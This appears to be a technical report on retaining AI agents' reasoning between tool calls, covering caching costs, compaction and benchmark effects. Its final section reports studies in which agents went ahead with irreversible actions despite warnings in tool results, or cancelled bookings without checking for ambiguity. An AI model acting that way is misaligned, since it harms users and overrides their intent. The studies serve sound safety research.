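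Anthropic calls this feature "preserved thinking", but Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, uses the same phrase for keeping reasoning across several user turns.

A harness can fail the check by making routine changes, such as putting the current time in its system instructions, adding a tool halfway through a task, or shortening an old tool result to save space. Edits made for safety can fail it too. If a tool result at step 5 contained a password, the developer would have to either leave it in the history or lose all the model's thinking from step 5 onwards. There is still a good argument for the check, because reasoning such as "the user has confirmed that this is a test server" is only safe to rely on in the conversation where the user confirmed it.

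#### Switching models

A harness may also change models during a task, either to save money or because a safety classifier has blocked a request. Each Claude model can read thinking blocks from only some of the others, and Anthropic's servers drop the rest without returning an error. On Anthropic's own API, a more capable model can generally read blocks from a less capable model of the same generation, but not the reverse. Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 can read blocks from all three, but only Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.2.

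Losing the earlier reasoning when models switch makes it harder to have an expensive model investigate a problem and a cheaper one carry out the plan. If Fable 5.2 does the first ten steps and Sonnet 5.5 takes over, Sonnet receives the tool calls and results but none of Fable's thinking, so any warning from Fable has to be in a message or a file. The same applies when a classifier blocks a Fable request and the harness falls back on Opus 5.5. In that case, the reasoning is lost just when the task has reached something that a safety system flagged.

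Anthropic nevertheless advises developers to leave unreadable blocks in the history, because they cost nothing while unreadable and the original model can use them again if the harness switches back. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it, so moving a conversation to an unrelated account also loses the reasoning, again without an error.

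#### Compaction

When a long task fills the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. OpenAI can do this on its servers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists compaction as a supported feature of that model. Compaction can remove tool results as well as reasoning, so it can do more damage than dropping only the reasoning. In the backup example, a summary might read "deleted 36 log and temporary files, 20 GB still needed". This is accurate, but it omits that B is corrupt, and the model can no longer reread the integrity check in the history.

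Some harnesses delete old material without summarizing it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a test of MiniMax's M2.7 model on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The harness removed all the model's replies and tool results once a run had used more than 30% of the context window. Deletion can improve results. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% on BrowseComp without context management and 67.6% with it, since at least a fifth of the questions otherwise overran the window. For a search agent, losing old material is better than running out of space, because the worst likely outcome is a repeated search. The risk is greater for an agent that deletes files, which can do permanent damage if it loses track of why it was keeping one.

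### Test scores with and without earlier reasoning

Two groups have measured the effect of dropping a model's reasoning. In its November 2025 post, MiniMax compared M2's scores on five benchmarks with the model's earlier thinking kept and with it discarded. The model could think at each step in both conditions, but in the second it couldn't see its previous thinking. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax removed that thinking before each call to the model.

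| Benchmark | Task | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau2 | Simulated customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Search and research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

M2 did better on all five benchmarks with its reasoning kept, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 problems. Chance could account for that if MiniMax ran each condition only once, and the post doesn't give the number of runs. MiniMax's later report lists software engineering and deep search as areas of particularly large gains, but it gives no figures, and the post's figures don't support the claim about software.

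A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a coding agent leaves much of its progress outside its thinking. It can look at the edited files and test results to see what it has tried and work out where to continue. An agent searching for an obscure fact has to keep track of which possibilities it has ruled out and why, and a list of old searches doesn't make that clear. Results from DeepSeek fit this explanation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model scored between 72 and 74 on SWE-bench Verified across several harnesses, including Roo Code, and stayed in that range even with thinking switched off.

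The 23-point gap on Tau2 is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Tau2 covers several kinds of customer service, and MiniMax doesn't say which of them its score of 87 includes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports an average of 76.9 for M2 across the categories, though its scores for M2 on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp match MiniMax's. If the 87 comes from a single category, the gap may not hold for the others.

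He, Ding and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology made the other comparison in their *DeepTool* project. They trained small open-weight models to solve problems by alternating between thinking and running code, then compared a version that kept its earlier thinking with one that passed on only the tool outputs. Keeping the earlier thinking improved results on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The relative gains were about 11% on both AMC 2023, an easier competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH500, where the model already did well, the relative gain was only 3%.

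He and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the two scores correspond to 72 and 62 correct answers in 240 attempts. When they report the comparison, they also don't say which of their trained models they used. The tasks were probably short, since the examples they built for training averaged only about four steps. That makes the gain more impressive in one way, because there was little earlier reasoning to lose, but the gain isn't direct evidence about a constraint that has to last from step 3 to step 40.

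Both comparisons may overstate how much a model depends on its earlier reasoning. MiniMax and He and colleagues trained their models on examples that included this reasoning, so removing it takes away useful information and gives the model unfamiliar input. A model that had always worked without its earlier reasoning might have learned to compensate by writing more in its visible messages or rereading old results. M2 may have had some training in this, because MiniMax's reinforcement learning system allows for harnesses that shorten or rewrite the history. A fairer test would train one model with its earlier reasoning kept and another with it removed, then run each the way it was trained. But the published comparisons are the relevant ones for someone building an agent with an existing model, because that model is already trained.

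These benchmarks all measure whether the model completed its task, and none isolates whether it was careful. Tau2 comes closest, because a customer service agent has to follow the company's rules to succeed. But Tau2 counts wrongly issuing a refund and wrongly refusing one as the same failure. A test of whether keeping earlier reasoning makes an agent more cautious would have to set a constraint early in a task, give the agent a reason to violate it much later, and compare the number of violations with the reasoning kept and with it dropped.

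## What retained thinking costs in context and caching

A developer pays for a model's thinking when the model writes it, and again each time a later request includes it. Anthropic bills thinking as output the first time and as input from then on, even if the developer never receives the text. OpenAI also bills reasoning as output. If a developer stores the conversation on OpenAI's servers, the harness doesn't have to resend the history, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input each time the conversation continues.

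Over a long turn, the repeated charge for processing old thinking as input can grow much larger than the one-time charge for generating it. Prompt caching reduces the repeated charge because the provider reuses its stored work on the unchanged part of the input. But the discount depends on keeping the history unchanged, so deleting old thinking to save money can cost more than keeping it.

### The cost of a 50-step turn

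Let *S* be the number of tokens that every request contains, such as the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. Each step adds *r* tokens of thinking, *a* tokens for the action and *o* tokens for the result. When the harness sends request *k*, the agent has finished *k* − 1 steps, so the request contains

*S* + (*k* − 1)(*r* + *a* + *o*)

tokens. Adding up all *N* requests gives the total input:

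*N*·*S* + (*r* + *a* + *o*) · *N*(*N* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of *N*. If a turn is twice as long, the model rereads about four times as much.

As an illustration, take *S* = 10,000, *N* = 50, *r* = 500, *a* = 100 and *o* = 1,000.

| | All tokens | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the first request | 10,000 | 0 |
| Input of the last request | 88,400 | 24,500 |
| Input of all 50 requests | 2,460,000 | 612,500 |
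| Output of all 50 requests | 30,000 | 25,000 |

We can compare the charges in input-token equivalents, each equal to the price of one ordinary input token. If output costs 5 times as much as input, writing the thinking costs 125,000 equivalents. Sending it back without caching costs 612,500, nearly five times as much.

Now suppose that storing a token in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and reading it costs 0.1 times. The harness sends 49 of the 50 stretches of thinking back at least once. The first time, their 24,500 tokens are stored in the cache, which costs as much as 24,500 × 1.25 = 30,625 ordinary input tokens. The other 588,000 tokens are repeats read from the cache, which cost as much as 58,800 ordinary input tokens.

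| Charge for thinking, in input-token equivalents | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Sending it back | 612,500 | 89,425 |
| Total | 737,500 | 214,425 |

Caching cuts the cost of the whole turn by 81%, from 2,610,000 equivalents to about 498,000. But thinking's share of the cost rises from 28% to 43%, because caching doesn't discount output.

As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists output at 5 times the input price on every current Claude model, and the cheapest cache writes at 1.25 times. Cache reads cost 0.1 times the input price on most models, but 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2. At Fable's prices, the model's thinking in this example costs $1.00 to generate. Sending it back costs $0.36 with caching and $4.90 without.

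Once caching works, developers will usually save more on thinking by having the model write less of it. In an example from *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic's cost-cutting tool set Opus 5.5 to low effort, among other changes, for LegalBench, a set of legal questions. The model wrote about 84% fewer thinking tokens, and its accuracy changed by less than a point. But low effort can reduce accuracy on harder work. Fable 5 scored 11.5% on a set of difficult coding tasks at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00. Martin warns that at low effort a model thinks less on hard steps and skips checks it would normally make.

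### Space in the context window

Thinking also takes up room in the context window that the agent could use for other things. In the example, it makes up 28% of the last request. As the turn gets longer, this share approaches *r*/(*r* + *a* + *o*), or 31%. A 128,000-token context window, the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, would fill up after about 73 steps with the thinking kept and 107 without it.

Thinking's share of the tokens each step adds depends heavily on how much the model thinks. According to OpenAI's June 2026 guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. At 5,000 thinking tokens per step, that share would be over 80%.

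A model can also reach its length limit while it is still reasoning. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written anything visible, and the developer still pays for the input and the reasoning. It suggests that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. On Claude 4.5 and later models, Anthropic accepts a request even if the input and the maximum output together exceed the context window, and the model stops when the window is full.

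Claude Haiku 5.5 also costs more per token for long prompts. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and the other rates also rise fivefold. The example's agent would exceed 100,000 tokens at request 58 with thinking retained, but would get to request 83 without it.

### Why an early change is expensive

Before a model writes anything, it processes its whole input, a stage called prefill. For each token it computes numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to refer back to that token later. OpenAI explains in its prompt caching guide that the cache stores these numbers, not the text. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server loads the stored numbers for that shared prefix, and the model processes only the tokens after it.

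The keys and values for a token depend on the tokens before it as well as on the token itself. For token *i* in a text *x*,

(*key*ᵢ, *value*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ᵢ)

If the harness deletes the thinking from step 1, the server can still reuse the numbers for the 10,000 tokens before it, but the model has to process everything after it again, even though the wording there hasn't changed. The model computed the numbers for those later tokens with the deleted thinking in its context, so they no longer match the shortened text.

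Adding to the end of the history does not have this effect, so caching suits agents well. Each request in the example is the previous request plus 1,600 new tokens.

With Claude, the harness marks where the cached part should end, or has Anthropic's servers mark the end of each request. It can't mark a thinking block, but the servers cache thinking along with the tool calls and results around it. They search at most 20 blocks back from the mark for an earlier cache entry. A step with thinking usually adds about three blocks, so the earlier entry is within range if the harness marks every request, but may not be if it leaves seven steps between marks.

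The table shows how Anthropic's rules as of 5 December 2026 differ from OpenAI's as of November 2026. Prices are multiples of the ordinary input price.

| | Claude | GPT-5.6 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Caching starts | When the developer requests it | By default |
| Standard lifetime and write price | 5 minutes, 1.25 | 30 minutes, 1.25 |
| Longer lifetime and write price | 1 hour, 2 | 12 hours, 2.5 |
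| Read price | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 or 0.025 on some newer ones | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra |
| Shortest prompt the company will cache | 512 to 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Cached tokens count towards rate limits | No | Yes |

The last row can matter for agents that retain a lot of thinking. The turn in the example sends nearly 2.5 million input tokens, and on OpenAI's models all of them count toward the developer's tokens-per-minute limit, regardless of price.

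From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI places the instructions from a request's top-level "instructions" field after the conversation, so a developer can change them without invalidating the cached history. But OpenAI charges the full input price for these instructions on every request. If the example's 10,000 fixed tokens were all in this field, they would cost 500,000 equivalents over the turn. They would cost 37,000 if the developer put them in a message at the start of the conversation, where the server can cache them.

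### What breaks the cache

Several ordinary changes force Claude to process old material again:

| Change since the last request | What the model has to process again |
|---|---|
| Different tool definitions | Everything |
| Different thinking mode or thinking budget | All the messages, and on some models the tools and instructions too |
| Different top-level effort setting | Potentially the same |
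| Edit to an old message or tool result | Everything from the edit onwards |
| Thinking block dropped by Anthropic's servers | Everything from that block onwards |
| Different model | Everything |
| A pause longer than the cache's lifetime | Everything |

On Anthropic's newest models, editing the history carries a double penalty, because it can also make the later thinking unusable.

The thinking settings belong in this table because Anthropic's servers write them into the prompt. In Anthropic's demonstration with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first request stores 1,370 tokens in the cache, and the second reads them back. The third request raises the thinking budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so nothing is read from the cache and the server stores the same 1,370 tokens again.

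#### Changing effort without losing the cache

A harness might raise the top-level effort setting to make the model think harder at one difficult or risky step. This changes text near the beginning of the prompt, so nothing after it matches the cache. At step 50 of the example, the change would add about 100,000 equivalents to the cost of one request, more than the cached cost of sending all the thinking back over the entire turn.

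On models that support it, the harness can instead put the new effort level in a system message at the end of the history. The beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the server finds its earlier entry and the model processes only the new message. OpenAI's equivalent, for supported models from GPT-6 on, is an item called "configuration_update". The harness adds it to the end of the input and leaves the top-level effort setting at its original value.

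Anthropic's pages differ slightly on which Claude models keep the cache when the effort changes. Martin, writing in September 2026, names Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's later documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists the three 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and every Fable model from 5.1 on, but not Opus 5. Claude Code also loses the cache on every effort change when it runs through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A developer can check by changing the effort once and looking at the next response's cached token count.

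A cruder method works on any model. The harness can add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to the newest user message, leaving everything before it intact. Anthropic recommended this in July 2026 but cautioned that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

#### Slow steps

Claude's standard cache entries last five minutes, and each use renews them. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so they include the time the model spends thinking and writing. If a response takes four minutes, the harness has about one minute to run the tool and send the next request.

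An agent that thinks at length and then runs a slow test suite can easily miss that deadline. If the cache expires just before the example's last request, the server has to store all 88,400 tokens again, which adds about 100,000 equivalents, the same as a careless change of effort. Paying for the one-hour lifetime throughout the turn would add about 66,000. One-hour caching is therefore worth buying if even one late expiry is likely, but not if the agent's tools all finish in seconds.

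Delegating work can cause the same problem. Martin points out that an agent's cache may expire while the agent waits for a subagent, a second agent working on part of the task. OpenAI's 30-minute minimum makes this less likely on GPT-5.6 and later, but it guarantees only the lower price. OpenAI doesn't promise that its servers will reuse the stored work, so a response may still be slow.

### When deleting old thinking pays

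At the end of the 50-step turn, the history contains 90,000 tokens. Of these, 10,000 are fixed, 25,000 are thinking, and 55,000 are actions and results. The user sends a new message, and the developer considers deleting the old thinking.

Each later request would then be 25,000 tokens shorter, which saves 2,500 equivalents at the cached price. But the first thinking block comes right after the fixed part, so the server has to store the 55,000 tokens of actions and results again. That costs 68,750 equivalents instead of 5,500 for reading them from the cache, a one-time loss of 63,250. The deletion saves money only after about 25 more requests.

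More generally, let *T* be the number of thinking tokens deleted and *K* the number of tokens that remain after the first deletion. If *w* is the write price and *c* the read price, the number of requests needed to break even is

*n* = *K*(*w* − *c*) / (*T*·*c*)

As cached reads get cheaper, there is less to gain from deleting anything:

| Read price | Models | Cached cost of sending thinking back during the turn | Requests before deletion pays |
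|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 | 89,425 | 25 |
| 0.05 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 60,025 | 53 |
| 0.025 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 45,325 | 108 |

On Fable 5.2, the developer would need two more turns of the same length to recover the cost of deletion. But if the model produced a lot of thinking, say 5,000 tokens per step, deletion would pay for itself after three requests at a read price of 0.1.

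For older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's servers delete earlier thinking whenever the user sends a new message, so the developer pays the one-time cost even when it isn't worthwhile. It rarely is in a conversation where long turns alternate with short questions. Anthropic lists better caching as a benefit of keeping earlier thinking on its newer models. OpenAI also keeps reasoning from all turns by default on GPT-5.6, and recommends limiting the model to the current turn's reasoning when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

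The best time to delete thinking is after the cache has expired. If the user comes back an hour after the 50-step turn, the server has to process the whole history again anyway, so leaving out 25,000 tokens saves 31,250 equivalents immediately at no extra cost. Martin likewise advises waiting to change the model or effort level until something else has already broken the cache.

#### How Claude's thinking clearing works

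Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a beta setting, clear_thinking_20251015, that lets developers have Anthropic's servers clear old thinking. Its "keep" option takes either "all" or the number of recent turns whose thinking should stay. The harness still sends the full history, and the servers remove the old thinking before passing the history to the model. Because the servers do the removal, it doesn't invalidate the remaining thinking blocks, as an edit by the harness could.

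Turning on the setting without a value for "keep" preserves only one turn's thinking, even on models that would otherwise keep all of it. A developer who turns it on to save money may therefore lose both the cache and the model's earlier reasoning.

The setting's lowest allowed value is one turn, and the turn in progress counts as that one, so the setting can't remove any of the current turn's thinking. An agent in the middle of a 300-step turn keeps all its thinking from that turn, including anything it concluded at step 3 about what it must not delete. If that turn is filling the context window, the developer has to remove something other than thinking.

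With a small value such as two, the servers also clear another turn's thinking each time a new turn begins. Each clearing breaks the cache early in the history, and if the turns are short, the agent may never make enough requests between clearings to recover the cost.

### Clearing tool results and compaction

Tool results take up twice as much space as thinking in the example, and Anthropic offers a similar setting for clearing them. Once the prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the servers replace the oldest results with a short note that they were removed. The servers keep the three most recent tool calls with their results. A developer can protect particular tools from clearing and set a minimum amount to clear, so that the servers don't break the cache to remove only a few tokens.

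Compaction goes further and replaces the whole conversation with a summary. To reduce the cost, Claude Code sends the existing history unchanged, followed by an instruction to summarize it, so the model can read the history from the cache. According to Anthropic's documentation, the compacted history is typically 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long.

At the end of the example's turn, with a read price of 0.1, the three methods compare as follows:

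| Method | One-time cost | Saving per later request | Requests before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all the thinking | 63,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Clear all but the last three tool results | 37,000 | 4,700 | 8 |
| Compact everything into a 2,500-token summary | 24,000 | 7,750 | 3 |

Compaction makes up for the lost cache soonest because almost nothing is left to process again, but it also removes the most information. In the backup example, the agent still has the integrity check that found copy B corrupt if its thinking is deleted, and it still has its conclusion that it must keep copy A if old tool results are cleared. After compaction, it has neither unless the summary mentions either one. Compaction is therefore a poor choice for an agent that still has dangerous steps ahead, unless the developer makes sure the summary includes such constraints. Anthropic's default summary instructions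 do ask for decisions and the reasons for them.

Using a cheaper model to write the summary can raise the cost. Each model has its own cache, so the second model has to process the whole history at full price. Opus 5.5 could summarize the example's history for about $0.07, most of it for writing the summary. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token, but its summary would cost about $0.16. Haiku 5.5 would cost less than either, at under a cent.

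Compaction costs more after a long break, when the cache has expired and Claude has to process the whole history again to summarize it. Continuing the old conversation would cost about as much, since that also requires reprocessing the history. If the user wants to abandon the last few steps, going back to an earlier point in the conversation is cheaper than either, because the server may still have that shorter history in its cache.

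In September 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing old context reduced token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. For long searches, finishing the task matters more than using fewer tokens. Cost probably fell by less than 84%, because many of the removed tokens would have been cheap cached reads, and each clearing forces the model to reprocess some of the remaining history.

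### How often agents hit the cache

The hit rate is the share of input tokens that a server reads from the cache. In the example, each token is new only once, so the best possible hit rate is 1 − 88,400/2,460,000, or 96%. Well-run agents can get close to that. OpenAI describes an agent with long instructions and frequent tool calls whose hit rate exceeded 90% in one deployment. Martin reports that about 93% of the prompt could be cached in tau2-bench retail, a customer service test. Caching reduced the cost by about 73% and didn't change the pass rate.

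Early results were less reliable. When o4-mini was new, a developer posted *Consistent cache breaks with o4-mini and previous_response_id* on OpenAI's forum, with a short test that continued one conversation for five requests. Of the four requests that could have used the cache, three read nothing from it and one read 1,458 of 2,551 tokens. The developer put the failure rate at nearly 75% and estimated that this often doubled or tripled the cost of running an agent. Nobody in the thread established the cause. The older GPT-4o did much better in the same test but still missed the cache occasionally.

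*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods more carefully: caching the whole conversation, caching only the system prompt, and excluding tool results from the cache. A research agent with a 10,000-token system prompt answered questions by searching the web, with 40 sessions for each model and caching method.

| Model | Cost reduction, whole conversation | Cost reduction, system prompt only | Change in waiting time, whole conversation | Change in waiting time, system prompt only |
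|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 81.4% | −9.5% | −10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.5% | −21.8% | −22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 41.4% | −6.0% | −6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 45.9% | +8.8% | −30.9% |

Waiting time here means the time until the response starts to arrive. Lumer and colleagues conclude that developers should cache only stable content such as the system prompt, because storing tool results takes time and other sessions won't reuse them.

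That advice doesn't apply to long turns. Other sessions won't reuse a tool result, but the same session resends it at every later step. The choice of method made little difference to cost in their test because, as they note, the system prompt was large compared with the rest of the conversation. In the 50-step example, the system prompt is only 11% of the last request. Caching only the system prompt would raise the total input cost from about 348,000 equivalents to just over 2 million, and all the retained thinking would be resent at full price.

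#### On an operator's own hardware

Anyone who runs an open-weight model pays for memory and processing time instead of tokens. The stored keys and values take up scarce memory on the GPUs that run the model. When that memory is full, the server has to discard one agent's keys and values to make room for another's.

In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects coding agents, using recordings of researchers in their own lab using Claude Code. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many requests as users did. The ratio of input to output tokens was about 21 times as high as in ordinary chat. Half the sessions lasted more than 36 minutes, and the longest ran for over two and a half hours. Each agent therefore holds a growing block of memory for a long time but uses it only between tool calls.

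Many servers discard the cached history they used least recently. This works badly for agents, because an agent whose test suite is about to finish looks as idle as one whose user has gone home. Ideally, a server would discard the history that will be needed latest. It can't know which that is, but Tiwari and colleagues found that the tool and its arguments give a good indication of when an agent will return. In their examples, tool calls took from 49 milliseconds to 83 seconds, and simple file listings were consistently fast. Their system predicts how soon each agent will return and prioritizes requests whose history is still in memory. It reduced the number of cached blocks discarded by a factor of 2 to 2.6 and finished whole sessions up to 3.5 times faster.

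Without such measures, hit rates can be very low. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports a test that replayed three agent workloads on a three-machine cluster. A server handling one request at a time could reuse 82.8% of the input on average. Under realistic load, the hit rate was 28.1% when the least recently used data was discarded first, and 39.8% with a method that took waiting time into account. At a 28.1% hit rate, a server running the 50-step example would reprocess about 440,000 thinking tokens if the misses were spread evenly, although the model wrote only 25,000.

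*ThunderAgent* (2026) found that keeping an agent's stored work in memory through long tool calls can raise the cache hit rate but reduce the total work a server completes, because the memory sits idle while other agents wait for it. Its system lowers an agent's priority the longer its tool runs, until another agent can take the space. Agents with slow tools are therefore the most likely to lose their stored work, and the more thinking they have kept, the longer it takes to process it all again when the tool's result arrives.

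## What an agent can judge only after it has seen a result

The main safety argument for thinking between tool calls is that it lets an agent use what it has just learned to judge a dangerous action.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete an idle database. The agent inspects it and finds that something wrote to it an hour ago. Perhaps an application still depends on the database and would break if it were deleted. Or perhaps a monitoring job made the write and nobody needs the database.

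Suppose also that 5% of the databases people describe as idle are really live, that deleting an idle one is worth 10, and that deleting a live one costs 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and so is everything calculated from them below. If *p* is the probability that the database is live, the expected value of deleting it is

10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below about 1%. At 5% it is −40.5, so an agent that takes the request at face value does worse than one that does nothing.

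### Four places for caution

The agent's estimate of *p* changes as it works. The table is based on the assumption that every live database and one in ten idle databases show recent writes.

| Place in the task | What the agent has just learned | Chance that the database is live |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | The request | 5% |
| After a routine result | The database's size and creation date | About 5% |
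| After a surprising result | Something wrote to it an hour ago | 34% |
| Immediately before the deletion | Which account made the write | Near 0% or near 100% |

Before its first action, the agent has only the request, its standing instructions and its list of tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, classifies actions by whether their effects can be undone, and notes that the tools available for a task largely determine this in advance. The agent can therefore work out that deletion is permanent and that it should inspect the database first. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to hold back, describes models that got the order wrong. When asked to move a traveler to another flight, they cancelled the existing booking, then discovered that there was no suitable replacement. Better reasoning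 at the start could have prevented that, but reasoning alone could not tell the agent whether this particular database is in use.

An agent usually has little to reconsider after a routine result, and long reasoning would mostly waste tokens. But a result can look routine because the tool left out the important part. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched. If the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of the other, the newest models tested (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. They never went ahead if the search also reported that there were two matches.

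More reasoning alone can't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in two situations if everything it can look up is the same in both. If the inspection tool doesn't report when the last write happened, the agent can't tell from the result and has to find another source or ask the engineer.

Fresh reasoning is most useful after a surprising result. Once the agent sees the recent write, the expected value of deletion drops to about −338, and the agent has a reason to find out which account made the write. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent's evidence as the set σ of all world states that could have produced its observations, and a claim φ as the set of states in which the claim is true. The evidence establishes the claim if σ ⊆ φ, refutes it if σ ∩ φ = ∅, and otherwise leaves it open. The claim "this database is idle"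 is still open after the agent sees the recent write, because a monitoring job could have made the write.

Just before the deletion, the agent has all the information it will get before acting, and it can still stop. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's beliefs, which software can always roll back by truncating the context, from changes to the outside world, which it can only partly reverse. A wrong conclusion about the write can therefore be fully undone until the agent acts on it by deleting the database.

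Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, the agent may act here only if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions: the evidence settles it, the user has resolved it after the agent raised it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. The agent can't meet the last condition if the deletion is permanent. This standard is stricter than the expected-value calculation, which would let the agent delete once *p* fell below 1%. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) similarly recommend that when an agent can't confirm a fact that its next action depends on, it should run one limited check, then either continue or hand the decision to a person. A sample instruction for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells the model to ask the user before actions that are hard to reverse, such as dropping database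 tables.

Sometimes the agent learns only partway through whether an action is reversible. Deleting a database by mistake does far less harm if last night's backup works than if it doesn't. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for developers to declare how reversible each tool call is. This helps an agent plan, but a label on the delete command doesn't show whether this particular database has a working backup. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and works out a recovery sequence for a proposed action, which a person can inspect before approving the action.

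### How reliably the agent has to notice

Let *q* be the probability that the agent notices the recent write on a live database and stops. If idle databases never showed recent writes, the expected value of giving the agent the task would be

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 9.5 − 50(1 − *q*)

This is positive only when *q* exceeds 0.81. At *q* = 0.6, the agent catches most of the live databases but still loses an average of 10.5 per task. At *q* = 0.9, it gains an average of 4.5. Thinking after results could raise *q* from 0.6 to 0.8, but the engineer would still do slightly better without the agent.

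Needless stops matter much less here. If one idle database in ten also shows recent writes, and the agent stops for those just as often, the break-even value of *q* rises only from 0.81 to about 0.83. Needless stops matter more when mistakes do less harm. If deleting a live database carried a penalty of 50 instead of 1,000, an agent that ignored every warning would still gain 7 per task, and frequent questions would mainly be a nuisance. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, it is a failure both to check in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks and to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

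Liu and colleagues measured something close to *q*. In 97 of their 263 pairs of tasks, the reason to stop appears only in a tool result. Here is what happened when 17 models ran the versions in which they should have stopped:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 62.6% |
| Received the warning and went ahead | 27.6% |
| Never came across the warning | 8.6% |
| Acted before the warning could appear | 1.2% |

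Claude Opus 4.7 did best, stopping in 79.4% of runs. With the payoffs in the database example, that rate would fall just short of breaking even. The comparison is loose because the tasks varied widely and half of the benchmark's tasks require reports instead of actions. These models are no longer the newest, and the later ones that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped every time the search returned a second match, although a count of two is a much clearer warning than a write of unknown origin.

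In about three-quarters of the failures in the table, the model had received the warning before it failed. So giving an agent the right information is often not enough, and the agent also has to change its next action in response.

### Planning for the result in advance

But an agent doesn't need new thinking to stop when it sees recent writes. Before its first action, it can write "inspect the database, and stop if there are recent writes" in its reasoning, and that sentence stays in its input. When the inspection result arrives, the model only has to match it to the condition. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that putting all the reasoning first prevents a model from adapting to what it observes. If the model follows its own rule and idle databases never show recent writes, the plan is worth the full 9.5.

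Some evidence suggests that conditions set in advance affect what agents do later. When Zhao and colleagues added a line to the system prompt limiting agents to what the user's words authorized, 36 older agents became much more careful. In cases where a search displayed one record but its count included a second, the share of runs in which they acted fell from 54% to 9%. In another test, users asked agents to delete things such as a folder that still contained one item. Agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user had wrongly said it was empty. Stating the assumption apparently gave them something to check the record against.

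However, the added line also reduced action by more than 20 points for most agents when only one record existed, so there was no mix-up to avoid.

Researchers in automated planning have long studied how much an agent can usefully decide in advance. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines a contingent plan as a tree in which each node is an action and each branch from it is something the agent might observe. If each result can be one of *m* kinds, a plan for *n* steps may need *mⁿ* paths. With three kinds of result (routine, alarming and ambiguous), ten steps give 59,049 paths. Because a tree that covers every possible observation can be prohibitively large, the paper has the agent plan as it goes. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) addresses the problem of finding the best plan with at most *k* branch points on any path. Allowing two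 branch points in the ten-step example would leave at most nine paths, but the agent would have to guess in advance which results are worth branching on.

A language model can avoid much of this growth because it doesn't have to write out every path. One general rule, such as "stop if anything suggests the database is in use", covers thousands of them. So the number of branches is a weaker argument for interleaved thinking than it first appears.

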